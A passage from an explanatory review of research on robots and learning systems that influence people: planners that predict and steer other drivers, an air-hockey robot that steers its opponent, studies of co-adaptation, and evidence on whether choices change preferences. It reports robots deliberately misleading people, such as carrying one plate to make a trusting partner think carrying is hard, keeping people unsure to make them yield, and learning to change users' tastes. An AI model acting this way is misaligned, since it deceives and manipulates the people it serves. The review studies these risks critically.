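The robot would also have to discover the strategy by chance. If it entertains him in only 5% of sessions, the chance that it does so in every session of any particular run of ten is about one in ten trillion. Learning would be much easier if his reactions improved a little after each session, because the robot could learn from each small increase in its score. But a small improvement could be hard to detect, because how much he laughs also varies from day to day for other reasons.

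Permanent changes to a person are especially hard for one robot to learn about, because it can see the person change only once and can't go back to compare the alternatives. A robot that learns from only one household is therefore more likely to change its user by accident than by planning. A fleet of robots could observe the same change in thousands of homes and might learn which early sessions tend to produce customers who are easy to please. To learn this, the fleet would need records covering enough different people and tastes, and people with similar tastes would have to respond in similar ways.

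More capable learners may be more likely to find the link. Krueger and colleagues also tried population-based training on a simulated news recommender in which recommendations changed users' interests by design, and it made those interests drift faster and further. But when they compared systems with the same accuracy, population-based training increased the drift only among those that predicted users' clicks correctly more than 60% of the time. At lower accuracy, it reduced the drift. Some learners may therefore fail to exploit an incentive only because they aren't capable enough, and a more capable version could start to exploit it.

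If designers gave a robot a model of how people respond to its actions, the robot wouldn't need to discover that link itself. It could work out in advance which actions would change a person's behaviour.

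## Robots built to plan around how people will react

For about a decade, robotics researchers have been giving robots models of how people react, usually to make the robots safer and easier to work with. An autonomous car that always stays out of other people's way may struggle to join a busy road, where a human driver would edge forward until someone made room. To use this tactic, the car has to predict how other drivers will respond to its movements.

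Sagheb, Parekh and colleagues explain in *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (2025) that methods of this kind combine an optimiser, which searches for the actions that earn the robot the most reward, with a model that predicts how the person will respond to each action. The robot directly controls only its own movements, but it can influence the person's by choosing the action that is predicted to get the most useful response.

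### Making another driver brake

*Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions* (Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues, 2016) presents a planner for cars that accounts for how another driver will react. It models that driver with inverse reinforcement learning, which works out what people value from how they behave. The driver's reward is a weighted sum of features such as speed and distance from other cars, and the method finds the weights that best explain how people drove.

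The car then solves two problems, one inside the other:

u_R* = argmax R_R(x, u_R, u_H*(x, u_R))

u_H*(x, u_R) = argmax R_H(x, u_R, u_H)

Here x is the state of the road, u_R is the autonomous car's planned steering and acceleration, and u_H is the human driver's. R_R is the car's reward and R_H is the driver's. The car uses the second line to predict the driver's best response to a given plan, and the first line to choose the plan that gives the car the highest reward after that response.

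Suppose a self-driving car gets a reward of 5 for merging ahead of another car, 2 for merging behind it, and −100 for crashing. A planner that treats the other car as an obstacle moving at constant speed may predict a crash if it merges ahead, so it merges behind and gets 2. A planner that predicts the other driver will brake merges ahead and gets 5.

The optimisation produced several tactics that nobody had programmed. The car merged in front of human drivers to slow them down, blocked two lanes to push them into a third, and backed up slightly at an intersection so that they would go first. A user study suggested that the car could get real people to respond as planned.

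The model simplifies people by assuming that the driver responds to the car but never tries to influence it. Sadigh (2017), in *Safe and Interactive Autonomy*, explains that the full two-player game would be too hard to compute and that people don't tend to behave as its solution predicts.

A car can also improve its model of a driver by testing them. In Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues' *Planning for cars that coordinate with people* (2018), the car inches forward at an intersection to see how the other driver reacts. Simulations in *Active Probing and Influencing Human Behaviors Via Autonomous Agents* (2023) show that watching passively can be misleading, because a driver stuck behind a slow car looks just like one who wants to go slowly.

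### Steering an opponent at air hockey

A robot can also learn how its partner's strategy changes without a prior model of what the partner values. In *Learning Latent Representations to Influence Multi-Agent Interaction* (Xie, Losey and colleagues, 2020), two robot arms played air hockey, one shooting and one blocking. After each shot, the shooter changed its aim to avoid where the blocker had just blocked. The blocker couldn't see where the next shot would go.

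Their method, LILI (Learning and Influencing Latent Intent), works like this:

1. A neural network compresses the record of the last shot into eight numbers, written z, which represent the opponent's next strategy.
2. A second network uses z to predict what will happen on the next shot. Training the two networks together makes z informative about the opponent.
3. The policy uses z to choose the blocker's movements.
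4. Training raises the policy's discounted reward over many shots, so the policy comes to favour blocks that lead the opponent into a more profitable strategy.

LILI blocked 91% of the last 100 shots, compared with 44% for a standard learning algorithm that didn't model the opponent. The robot also earned a bonus for blocks on the left, and LILI got the opponent to aim left 41% of the time. Since the opponent never aimed at the same place twice in a row, it could have aimed left at most half the time. When Xie and colleagues trained a version that maximised its reward for each shot separately, the opponent's shots stayed evenly spread between left, middle and right. So the robot learned to steer its opponent only when its training counted the reward from later shots.

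However, the opponent was another robot following a simple rule. LILI was too brittle to play against people, because it had learned to block with the edges of its paddle and missed when their shots were imperfect. The short-sighted version instead played against one expert human, who also aimed away from the last block. It stopped 29 of 40 shots, while the standard algorithm stopped 18 of 40. This suggests the robot could anticipate a person's changing strategy, but it doesn't show that the robot could influence that strategy.

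### The robot that carried one plate

People also adjust to what they think a robot can do, and a robot can exploit this. In *Robots that Take Advantage of Human Trust*, Losey and Sadigh (2019) give the example of a person and a robot laying a table. In each of two rounds, one of them can bring up to two plates. Both get a point for every plate on the table at the end, but the robot loses 0.2n² points for carrying n plates at once, and the person loses 0.25n². The person doesn't know the robot's penalty.

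| | Robot carries | Person carries | Robot's reward | Person's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person knows the robot's cost | 2, then 2 | 0 | 2.4 | 4 |
| Person trusts the robot | 1, then 0 | 0, then 2 | 2.8 | 2 |

The robot brings a single plate, which leads a trusting person to conclude that carrying plates is hard for it. The person then brings two, leaving the table one plate short. A more suspicious person who already had good reason to think that carrying was easy for the robot wouldn't be misled, and the robot would bring all four plates.

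A robot can mislead a person without leaving them worse off. In a simulation where a person and a robot pushed a table together, the robot first pulled it the wrong way so that the person would take over. Both had lower costs than under the two other strategies the researchers tried.

Losey and Sadigh also ran an experiment in which ten people used a keyboard to balance a virtual pole on a cart, with help from a virtual robot. The robot's goal was to keep the pole up and to get the person involved. One version always helped, while the other began by unbalancing the pole. People spent more of the time controlling the cart with the second version, but the pole stayed up for less of the time.

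People felt they understood the two versions about equally well, but they misunderstood the one that unbalanced the pole. Their ratings of whether the robot shared their goal of keeping the pole upright fell from 5.60 to 3.45 on a seven-point scale. The robot didn't learn either strategy, because the researchers set both by hand. They suggest that similar behaviour could be useful in rehabilitation, where patients may do too little if a robot helps too much.

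### Learning influence from recordings

Trying out tactics on people until something works can be unsafe or impractical. In *Learning to Influence Human Behavior with Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Levine and Dragan (2023) trained an agent entirely on recordings of pairs of people playing a version of *Overcooked*, the cooking game from the previous section. Offline reinforcement learning learns a policy from stored data, without trying anything out, and can combine pieces of different recordings. In one game a player puts a plate on the counter, and in another a player picks up a plate that happens to be nearby. From these, the agent can learn that leaving a plate beside someone may get them to serve the soup, even though nobody in the recordings used this tactic.

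The researchers then had ten people play with the agent. In one game, it left a plate next to its partner, and the partner dropped an onion to serve the soup. In another experiment, where tomato soups were worth double, the agent estimated its partner's current strategy much as LILI does. It blocked the way to the onions until the partner went for tomatoes, then returned to its own work.

To check that people's behaviour had changed, Hong and colleagues also paired the agents from the tomato experiment with a program that always fetched onions. All the agents did about equally well with this program, which suggests that the best agent's advantage came from its effect on people. Their other evidence is weaker. Teams earned more in the last 100 steps of a game than in the first 100, but the first soup takes time to make, so earnings could rise even if the agent had no influence on people.

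The game gave the agent no way to talk. A real kitchen robot could simply tell its partner that tomato soup is worth more.

### People catch on

A robot's tactic for influencing people may stop working once they have seen it repeatedly. In *Towards Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction*, Sagheb, Mun and colleagues (2022) tested the kind of planner Sadigh's team had used for cars. Ten people drove a simulated car with a steering wheel and pedals, and 45 others watched the start of each encounter online and chose whether to yield or pass. Everyone met the autonomous car 36 times, on a highway, at an intersection and at a roundabout.

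The autonomous car's reward at each moment was

r = −(speed of the person's car) − 10 × (1 if there is a crash, otherwise 0)

so it gained by slowing people down, while they scored points for making progress. By the last encounters, the online participants were passing it significantly more often and the drivers were getting significantly further. The drivers had practised alone until they reached expert scores, so the change was probably not just a matter of better driving. (The online participants' behaviour didn't change significantly at the roundabout, where they had rarely yielded in the first place.)

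Sagheb and colleagues tried to preserve the robot's influence by making it less predictable. They added a term to its total reward:

R = Σr + λH(b)

Here b is the person's belief about whether the robot wants to avoid a collision. H(b) is the entropy of that belief, which measures how uncertain the person is, and λ sets how much this uncertainty counts. The robot therefore gets more reward when the person can't tell whether it will get out of their way.

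An experiment compared two versions of a real drone that repeatedly crossed the paths of 11 people as they walked back and forth across a room. The ordinary version always gave way at the same distance, while the unpredictable version varied the distance. Over 25 crossings with each version, the unpredictable one spent less time backing away. But the ordinary drone's loss of influence over those crossings was not statistically significant (p = 0.09). The experiment is therefore better evidence that unpredictability makes people yield than that it stops influence from fading. The result is also uncomfortable, because the drone made people yield by keeping them unsure whether it would hit them.

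In the 2025 framework, the robot instead learns how a person adapts. It considers several possible models of the person, updates the probability of each as it watches, and plans for the effect of its actions on later encounters. In studies with 11 people and a drone, and with 20 people in simulated cars, Sagheb and colleagues found that the framework controlled the robot's influence better than existing methods did over more than 25 encounters. *Socially Adaptive Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) used virtual reality to examine how people interact at intersections with a car that adapts its behaviour to theirs.

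Fading influence may partly protect people from a car that drives aggressively, but it would probably protect them less from a companion robot. The drivers scored fewer points when the car slowed them down, so they had a reason to find a way around it. The older man enjoys the joke, so he has no such reason to resist it.

### Putting feedback in the planner

In most of these studies, the robot influences people in order to achieve something else. A car that makes a driver brake so that it can merge has little more to gain from influencing that driver once it is in the lane. Some reward functions, such as the one for slowing people down, come closer to rewarding influence itself, but even then the robot is trying to change something that an outsider can measure.

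The hazard arises if a designer replaces R_R, the robot's task reward, with the person's feedback, even if the rest of the method stays the same. The companion robot's planner would predict how the man would react to each possible action and choose the one with the best predicted reaction. If the robot also planned across sessions, as LILI does across shots, it could have the influence incentive described in the previous section.

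The 2025 framework from Sagheb and colleagues allows for this, because the hidden variable z can stand for a person's preferences as well as their strategy. They count a robot as influential if its policy earns more than its initial policy did and the person behaves differently in response. By that definition, a robot that raised its score by teaching the man to prefer jokes would be influencing him successfully, even if he had not agreed to it and was no better off.

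None of the studies described so far used a physical robot that both modeled how a person changes from one encounter to the next and took that person's feedback as its reward. Losey and Sadigh included the person's involvement in the robot's goal, but their robot was virtual and they chose its tactics themselves. The museum guide robot Lindsey learned from engagement, but with so many first-time visitors it had little opportunity to learn how one visit affected the next. ARIO learned how to get a particular reader's attention, but only over two hours.

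These experiments therefore don't show how well the combination would work on people. But the parts exist, and a company could combine them without publishing anything. Hong and colleagues warn that influencing people under the wrong objective can do harm, and cite recommender systems as an example.

### Consent to being influenced

There is a good case for some intended influence. Sadigh argues in *Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles* that it can make driving more efficient and often safer. Intended influence can also help a team divide up its work or encourage a patient to practise. And a robot can't avoid influencing people. Sagheb and colleagues point out that if an autonomous car always yields, people may learn to drive aggressively around it. No car could get everyone's consent to every such effect, and human drivers also influence each other without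 asking, for example when they edge into a lane.

A car often influences people who didn't choose to use it. For example, its passenger might get home sooner because another driver had to brake. *Maximizing Road Capacity Using Cars that Influence People* (2018) acknowledges that a car optimising its own reward can implicitly "manipulate" a human driver's actions. *Courteous Autonomous Cars* (2018) warns that planners based on game theory are making cars more aggressive, and proposes building in courtesy. A planner could, for example, subtract from the car's reward according to how much worse off its actions leave the other driver. This would reduce the harm to other drivers, but they still wouldn't have agreed to be influenced.

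One useful test is whether a tactic would still work if the person knew about it. A driver who understands why a car is edging into the lane will probably still brake. The trick with the plates fails once the person knows how easily the robot can carry them, and the unpredictable drone relies on people not knowing what it will do. Tactics that depend on people's ignorance need a much stronger justification.

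Agreement in advance can sometimes provide one. A stroke patient might accept a robot that occasionally helps less than it could, without needing to know when. The older man could likewise agree to a robot that encourages him to exercise, and check later whether it was doing so. If he agreed to a robot that does whatever gets the best reaction from him, he would have very little idea what he was agreeing to.

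## How people change their behaviour around an adapting robot

People adjust to robots even when nobody designed the robots to influence them. They speak more slowly to one that mishears them, or move a chair it keeps hitting. If the robot is also learning, it and the person are each adapting to the other's changing behaviour.

When people change their behaviour around a robot that is also adapting, the process is called co-adaptation. *Identifying Interaction Patterns of Tangible Co-Adaptations in Human-Robot Team Behaviors* (van Zoelen, van den Bosch and colleagues, 2021) defines it as a process in which at least two parties change their behaviour or mental models (their pictures of how things work) at the same time, as the task or team changes. Neither party has to be trying to change the other.

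### Who gives way

Suppose the older man gets up after 10 minutes of exercise, while the companion robot plans sessions of 30. Each week, both move part of the way towards the other:

h ← h + a(r − h)

r ← r + b(h − r)

Here h is how long the man exercises, r is how long the robot plans for, a is the man's adaptation rate, and b is the robot's. Both lines use the previous week's values.

If a is 0.1 and b is 0.3, the man is at 12 minutes after a week and the robot is at 24. They eventually meet at 15. If we swap the rates, so that the man adapts faster, they meet at 25. In general, they settle at

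(b × h₀ + a × r₀) / (a + b)

where h₀ and r₀ are the starting points. Each starting point counts in proportion to the other side's rate, so the slower side gets more of its way. A robot that never adapts (b = 0) gets its full 30 minutes if the man keeps adjusting. If both rates are 1, each side jumps to where the other one was, and they swap places for ever, like two people trying to pass in a corridor.

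Real people don't adapt at a constant rate, and some won't adapt at all. But in the model, when a robot learns slowly, the person has to do more of the adapting. A designer might cause this as a side effect of slowing the robot's learning to keep its behaviour steady. Sharing one policy across a large fleet of robots could have the same effect, because one household's reactions would barely change that policy.

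The model also shows how easily a robot can mistake a person's accommodation, meaning what he does to fit in with the robot, for his preference. Once the man and the robot have both settled on 25 minutes, the robot's latest records show him exercising for 25 minutes, exactly as planned. He might still choose 10 minutes if the robot let him.

Researchers rarely measure how fast people and agents adapt to each other. *Mapping Human-Agent Co-Learning and Co-Adaptation* (Kumar, Chen and Wang, 2024) covers 77 studies from before January 2024, only two of which reported learning rates. Most of the 77 were laboratory experiments, though one followed families who had a social robot at home for a month. Fifteen had fewer than ten participants. Kumar and colleagues call for longer studies, which could show which side adapted to the other as well as whether the team improved.

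The relevant studies are hard to find because their terminology varies. Of the 77 studies, 26 used the term "mutual adaptation", 19 "co-adaptation", 17 "co-learning", 13 "mutual learning" and 9 "co-evolution", with some overlap. Researchers use "co" to mean either "mutual" or "collaborative", so a study's title may not show whether both the person and the robot changed.

### Teachers who change their methods

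People who train a robot start adapting to it within a single session. In a 2006 experiment described in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal asked 18 people to teach a simulated robot called Sophie to bake a cake. The participants could drag the mouse at any time to send Sophie a reward between −1 and 1. If they clicked on an object first, the reward was supposed to be about that object.

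The instructions described these rewards as feedback, but many people used them to tell Sophie what to do next. Fifteen of the 18 praised an empty bowl or tray that was still on the shelf. Sophie had done nothing useful with it yet, so the praise could only have meant something like "use this one". These people were adapting their teaching as if Sophie could take hints, but her learning algorithm, Q-learning, treated the praise as a reward for what had already happened.

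Like most trainers, Sophie's teachers favoured praise, which made up 69.8% of their rewards on average. Several said they thought she would learn better that way. Thomaz and colleagues suggest another explanation. Sophie didn't stop or undo anything when somebody scolded her, so people may have concluded that she was ignoring them and given up on blame.

Many people tried the object-specific rewards early on but later stopped, explaining that these didn't seem to work. They were right, because the software treated them like any other reward.

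The number of rewards people gave per action rose over the first three quarters of training, although the researchers had expected them to lose interest. People said they gave more feedback once they realised it was helping. Many also noticed that Sophie improved in sudden jumps, as Q-learners of this kind tend to appear to do. All but one person managed to teach her the task. So co-adaptation can make teaching easier if the teacher can see some results.

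A teacher can also misunderstand the robot. In Hilpert, Baraka and colleagues' *Can you see how I learn?* (2025), people watched videos of learning agents and readily explained their behaviour in terms of goals, knowledge and decisions. In the first of two experiments, which had nine participants, some comments implied that the agent was trying to reach the exit as safely as possible, although its reward didn't include safety. Someone who believed that might see no need to teach the agent to be careful.

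### Partners who hold their ground

When a person and a robot share a physical task, one of them often has to give way before they can proceed. In *Human-robot mutual adaptation in collaborative tasks*, Nikolaidis, Hsu and Srinivasa (2017) studied this with HERB, a robot that helps carry a table through a door. HERB sees the door better when it goes through facing forwards, but its partner may want to turn the table the other way.

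In the bounded-memory model, people decide what to do based only on the last few steps. When the person's plan conflicts with the robot's, the person switches to the robot's plan with probability α, which represents how adaptable they are. α ranges from 0 (never switches) to 1 (switches immediately). Because α isn't known in advance, the robot starts with its own plan and observes how the person responds.

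Suppose the robot considers five values of α (0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1) equally likely, for an average of 0.5. If the person refuses to switch, the robot multiplies the probability of each value by 1 − α, the chance that a person with that α would refuse, and rescales the results to add up to 1. Its average estimate falls to 0.25 after one refusal and to about 0.17 after two. The full model also allows for occasional random actions. The robot then plans ahead using these probabilities. It keeps pushing for its own plan while the person seems likely to switch, and otherwise gives in.

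The researchers tested this online with 69 people, who clicked buttons to turn the table and watched videos of the result. Everyone had initially chosen the direction that HERB didn't favour. Of the people whose robot estimated their adaptability, 57% ended up using its plan, compared with 26% of those whose robot had learned their preference by swapping roles with them. A third version of HERB never gave way, so everybody had to adapt to it. People rated this version less trustworthy than the one that estimated their adaptability.

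In an earlier pilot with 30 people, the robot sometimes mistook insistence for accommodation. Its model assumed that people remembered only one step. In 23% of the samples, the person and the robot switched plans at the same time and then both switched back, like two people trying to pass each other in a corridor. The person was returning to their original plan, but because the robot had just been following that plan, it inferred that the person was copying it. Giving the model a three-step memory let it distinguish the two cases.

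People also learned how adaptable the robot was. In a follow-up, 43 people carried the table with HERB in two rounds, and between rounds the robot forgot what it had learned about them. Those who had kept to their own plan in the first round trusted HERB more afterwards, but only 13% of them switched to its plan in the second. In another experiment, 58 people carried the table and then had to pass HERB in a hallway. Of those who had refused to adapt to the robot when carrying the table, 79% refused again in the hallway. Several said they had seen the robot give way and expected it to do so again. Of those who had adapted when carrying the table, only half adapted in the hallway.

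A robot that gives way can teach people to stick to their own plans. This is good for people who know what they want, but it can leave the team with a worse plan. In this experiment the robot's plan was better because the researchers had defined it that way. A home robot's designers may be less sure which plan is better.

Mahmud, Li and Wang (2025), in *Mutual Adaptation in Human-Robot Co-Transportation with Human Preference Uncertainty*, model a partner whose patience runs out. A person and a robot carry an object through gaps between obstacles, and the robot leads at first. The person's stubbornness at step k is

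φ(k) = φ(0) × exp(g(k)/η)

where φ(0) is their initial stubbornness and g(k) is their accumulated discomfort, which grows whenever the team heads for a gap they probably wouldn't have chosen. A higher η (eta) means a more tolerant person. Once φ passes 1, the robot follows the person for the rest of the trip. That happens when g exceeds η × ln(1/φ(0)), so a person with η = 15 puts up with three times as much discomfort as an equally stubborn starter with η = 5.

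To estimate η, the researchers showed 20 people videos of a robot leading the way and asked when they would stop following. They then simulated the trips, including one layout where the person and the robot preferred different gaps. The least tolerant simulated partner, with η = 5, took over early and went through their own gap. Partners with η of 10.5 and 15 took over at steps 42 and 66. By then they were so far along the robot's route that they preferred it too, so they led the robot through the gap it had chosen.

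In that layout, a combined measure of distance and collision risk was about 22% lower on the two tolerant partners' trips than if the person had led throughout. With the impatient partner, it was only 3% lower. But in a log of the tolerant partners' trips, the person would appear to have been in charge and to have freely chosen the robot's route. A robot that learned preferences from such logs would infer that these partners had wanted its route all along.

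*Mathematical Models of Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2017) also reports experiments in which teams performed better when the person and robot adapted to each other than when only the robot adapted. This held for handling objects together, moving around each other, and sharing control of a robot. People trusted both kinds of robot about equally, even though a mutually adapting robot sometimes steers people away from what they prefer, as Nikolaidis, Hsu and colleagues (2017) explain in *Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy*.

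### Homes rearranged for a vacuum cleaner

The best evidence of how people accommodate a robot over months comes from robot vacuums. For *Domestic Robot Ecology* (2010), Sung, Grinter and Christensen gave Roombas to 30 households around Atlanta and made 149 home visits over about six months. At first, all the households expected to run the robot throughout their home. But it got stuck, dragged wires around and broke a full-sized mirror, so people started to change their homes. One put a book under a lamp to stop the robot climbing onto it, and another cut the tassels off a rug. By the sixth month, folding rugs and putting away wires before each run had become a habit. Many people ran the robot in one room at a time.

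In *Living with a Vacuum Cleaning Robot*, Fink, Bauwens and colleagues (2013) found similar changes in nine Swiss households. One man put his coffee table on the sofa whenever he ran the robot, throughout the six-month study. A woman moved stacks of magazines that had been in her living room for over two years, because she felt sorry for the robot when it bumped into them. She was pleased with the extra space, but households generally disliked having to adjust their homes. Only three made the robot part of their routine, four used it occasionally, and two stopped using it.

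Changes in who does the cleaning may not last. In a study by Forlizzi, reported by the US National Science Foundation, the Roomba got more men and younger family members involved in cleaning. Fink and colleagues saw children help at first, but the robot didn't permanently change who was responsible for cleaning.

These vacuums didn't adapt and couldn't even map a house, so the households did all the adapting, as in the model with b = 0. But Sung and colleagues found that some people forgave early accidents because they thought the robot was still learning its way around. People may give a robot that seems to be learning some of the patience they would give a real learner.

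A vacuum that did learn would record clear floors and fewer accidents in such a home, and might attribute these to its own navigation when somebody had in fact picked up the wires. If its maker pooled data from many homes, the households that had given up on the vacuum would supply no new data, so the average would improve partly because the least satisfied people had left.

### When silence counts as approval

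Suppose the companion robot often parks beside the man's armchair, where he has to step around it to get up. He dislikes this every time. The robot parks there 20 times a week, and in the first week he tells it to move 16 of those times. It moves, but next time it parks in the same place. He gets tired of asking, and each week he corrects it half as often as the week before.

The robot's software counts every uncorrected use of a habit as approval. After four weeks, it will keep the habit if the approval rate is above 50%.

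| Week | Corrections | Silences | Approval rate so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 4 | 20% |
| 2 | 8 | 12 | 40% |
| 3 | 4 | 16 | 53% |
| 4 | 2 | 18 | 63% |

The software keeps the habit, which it would have dropped if it had checked after one week. Collecting more data made the decision worse because the man was changing in the meantime, and the delay was part of what changed him. He stopped correcting the robot because correcting it didn't work. He adapted faster than the robot did, so its feedback improved although its behaviour hadn't.

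Silence is weaker evidence of approval when an unhappy person is less likely to speak up. Suppose the robot starts out 50% sure that the man approves of a parking spot, and he never complains about a spot he likes. If he would correct a bad spot 80% of the time, a single silence should raise the robot's confidence to 1/(1 + 0.2), or about 83%. If he is so tired that he would correct it only 10% of the time, silence should raise it to 1/(1 + 0.9), or about 53%. The software wrongly gives his silences in the fourth week the same weight as those in the first.

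COACH, which was built for policy-dependent feedback, avoids this mistake because silence leaves its policy unchanged. But if the man has stopped complaining, COACH gets no feedback that would make it drop the habit either.

The numbers in this example are invented, and the experiments described here didn't test whether a home robot would make this error. The closest evidence, from Sophie's teachers, is mixed. Like the man, they stopped using signals that seemed to do nothing, but they gave more feedback overall once they saw that it was helping. The man might never have tired of complaining if the robot had moved to the wall after the second or third complaint and stayed there. Sophie's teachers also trained it for only one session, whereas the man lives with his robot.

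He still wants the robot to park by the wall, so anyone who asked him would discover the mistake. That check works only because he has gone silent without changing what he wants.

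## Whether robots change what people want

If a man stops complaining about where his robot parks, he may have given up, or he may have come to like having it beside him. The record is the same in either case, but what he wants has changed only in the second.

The choice between exercise and entertainment raises the same problem. Imagine that the older man picks each day's session himself, and that over three months he goes from choosing entertainment on four days out of ten to choosing it on nine. Four different changes could produce that record:

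| What changed | Why he picks entertainment | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Only his behaviour | The robot takes ages to set up the exercises, and he can't be bothered to wait | He exercises again as soon as the robot is out of the house |
| A belief | He thinks the exercises aren't helping | He exercises again once a physiotherapist shows him that his balance has improved |
| A skill | He has forgotten how to do the harder movements | He exercises again after somebody reteaches him |
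| A preference | He would rather be entertained | He still picks entertainment with the robot gone, the facts in front of him and the movements easy |

A changed preference is the hardest of the four explanations to demonstrate, because you have to rule out the other three. More data of the same kind won't help, because the log would look the same under all four.

*How are preferences revealed*, an economics paper, draws a related distinction between revealed preferences, the tastes that would explain what a person does, and normative preferences, which represent the person's actual interests. The two are more likely to differ when people choose passively, when they have little experience of the options, or when the benefits and drawbacks of a choice come at different times. The benefits of exercise come late, so the man's choices may be a poor guide to his interests even if the robot has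 had no effect on him.

### An argument in three steps

Franklin and Ashton (2022), in *Preference Change in Persuasive Robotics*, argue that a robot can't adapt to what people want without also affecting it. Their short paper reports no experiment of its own. The argument goes like this:

1. A robot that adapts to a person changes what that person does.
2. Doing something can create a preference for it, as well as express one that the person already had. Here they rely on Ariely and Norton (2008), in *How actions create--not just reveal--preferences*.
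3. So a robot that learns a person's preferences also changes them.

They add that a robot could change people's preferences in whatever way suits its objective, for example by making people more predictable and so easier to serve.

Franklin and Ashton write that a robot "can and will" change what people want, but if behaviour can create preferences, it follows only that a robot may do so. In the parking spot example, the man learned to step around the robot without coming to like it, so a change in behaviour does not always change preferences. Each step of the argument therefore needs its own evidence, including on which kinds of behaviour create preferences and how long those preferences last.

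### Going along with robots

Good evidence supports the first step, at least over a half-hour period. Franklin and Ashton cite an experiment in which people were more likely to follow instructions from a robot than from a tablet. Experiments on conformity, in which people change their answers to match a group, show how such influence works and where its limits are.

In *Humans Conform to Robots*, Salomons, van der Linden and colleagues (2018) had 30 people play a game with three small, snowman-shaped robots. In each of 20 rounds, the player saw six whimsical drawings and picked the one that best matched a word such as "irony". Half the players then saw the robots' choices, and all players could change their answer. In six rounds, the researchers had all three robots choose a different drawing from the player's.

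In those rounds, players who could see the robots' choices switched to them 28.9% of the time, compared with 5.6% for players who couldn't. Most of the players who saw the choices said they had switched because the robots seemed smarter or because a majority is usually right. That is a change of belief, and it often didn't last. Of the players who switched and then found out the robots were wrong, 56% never switched again. Nobody switched in the round with the clearest answer, and one player said they deliberately went against the robots after feeling manipulated.

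Salomons, Strohkorb Sebo and colleagues ran a follow-up study with 63 people, *A Minority of One against a Majority of Robots*, and concluded that robots can also cause conformity through peer pressure. Someone who gives in to pressure may change only what they say.

Children seem to be more susceptible than adults to influence from robots. In *Children conform, adults resist*, Vollmer, Read and colleagues (2018) repeated Solomon Asch's 1950s experiment, in which people say aloud which of three lines matches another line. The answer is obvious, but the rest of the group sometimes gives the same wrong answer first. Sixty adults did the task alone, with three people who were in on the experiment, or with three humanoid robots. Adults were less accurate with the human group than alone, but the robots didn't reduce their accuracy.

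The researchers then tested 43 children aged seven to nine, either alone or with the robots. Children with the robots did worse when the robots gave wrong answers, and 74% of their mistakes in those trials matched the robots' answers. They did no worse when the robots were right, so the robots weren't just distracting them. Vollmer and colleagues acknowledge that the children may have been deferring to the adult who brought in the robots.

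Neither team tested anyone again after the session, so nobody knows whether the influence outlasted the robots' presence. Salomons and colleagues cite work by Brandstetter and colleagues in which people kept using a robot's choice of words after the conversation ended, but adopting someone's words doesn't show a change in what a person wants.

Moral judgements are closer to preferences, and a robot may be able to shift them with a single question. Jackson and Williams (2019), in *Language-Capable Robots may Inadvertently Weaken Human Moral Norms*, showed 58 people a video of a person giving an order to a humanoid robot in a laboratory. In one version, the person asked the robot to knock over "the computer", and the robot asked whether to knock over the left one or the right one. In the other, they talked about inspecting a computer.

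Before and after the video, viewers rated how acceptable it would be for the robot to knock a computer over. Ratings rose more among those who had heard the robot ask which computer to knock over. The difference was large, about one standard deviation. *A Bayesian Analysis of Moral Norm Malleability during Clarification Dialogues* (Williams, Jackson and Lockshin, 2018) reports an earlier version of the experiment that used only written descriptions. The average rating among 47 people rose from 2.38 to 3.83 on a seven-point scale, still just below the midpoint.

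The written survey took about four minutes on average, and in both studies people gave their second rating right after the exchange. Jackson and Williams say it remains to be seen whether the effect would last beyond the experiment. They also point out that the human's order could have caused the change, since viewers never heard the order without the robot's question. Or viewers may have concluded that the computers weren't important after all, without changing their moral standards.

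*Exploring persuasive interactions with generative social robots* (2025), a more recent study of a robot that runs on generative AI, found a gap between what people did and what they thought. One participant said the robot wasn't persuasive at all but went along with all three of its suggestions. The researchers compared participants' attitudes to the topics before and after the conversation and found no sign of change.

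### Liking what you have chosen

Psychologists have long studied the second step, from behaviour to preference. Ariely and Norton describe a classic experiment by Festinger and Carlsmith, who paid people to do a boring task and then tell somebody else that it was enjoyable. People who were paid a little later said they liked the task more than people who were paid a lot did, and they were keener to come back for a similar experiment. The usual explanation is that the small payment didn't seem enough to justify a lie, so people concluded they must have enjoyed the task.

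Ariely and Norton call the longer-term version "self-herding". A person does something for a trivial reason, later takes the memory of doing it as evidence of liking it, and does it again. The older man might choose jokes on Monday because he slept badly, and by Friday think of himself as someone who prefers jokes. Ariely and Norton leave open whether he would actually enjoy the jokes more or only believe that he does. If he only believes it, a few good exercise sessions might correct the belief.

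Much of the older evidence also has a statistical flaw, which Chen and Risen pointed out. In the standard experiment, people rate some items, choose between two that they rated equally, and then rate everything again. The chosen item's rating usually rises. But ratings are rough, so someone who gives both jokes and quizzes a 4 might really like jokes at 4.4 and quizzes at 3.6. That person will probably choose jokes, and may well give them a 5 the next time, even though their preferences haven't changed. A robot that sees its user choose jokes and then rate them higher could make a similar mistake and treat an existing preference as one it had created.

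Sharot, Velasquez and Dolan (2010), in *Do Decisions Shape Preference?*, avoided this flaw by having people choose blind. Twenty-one participants rated 80 holiday destinations. They then made choices between pairs of destinations that they believed had flashed up too briefly to see, but the screen had shown only nonsense symbols. After each choice, the screen showed the destination they had supposedly picked. Participants later rated these destinations slightly higher than before. In two further experiments, with 19 and 20 people, a computer made the choice, and ratings didn't change significantly.

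If that result carries over to robots, how a session starts could matter. A robot that starts telling a joke without asking is like the computer in the experiment. A robot that asks "exercises or a joke?" just after a cheerful song gets the man to choose for himself, and he may then take his choice as evidence of his own taste. So offering people a choice, which seems more respectful, could affect their preferences more if the robot also chooses when to ask.

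Later studies support a modest effect. *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them* (Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman, 2021) combined 43 studies that corrected for the flaw, with 2,191 participants in total. The average effect was 0.40 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.32 to 0.49).

But the effect may not extend to choices with real stakes. Alós-Ferrer and Granic (2021), in *Does choice change preferences?*, used lotteries that paid real money. Participants first chose between lottery A and another lottery, randomly assigned to be obviously better or obviously worse, which led them to reject or take A. They then chose between A and a new lottery, B, that was neither clearly better nor clearly worse. People who had taken A earlier picked it about as often as people who had rejected it. The experiment was large, and the researchers had committed to their analysis in advance.

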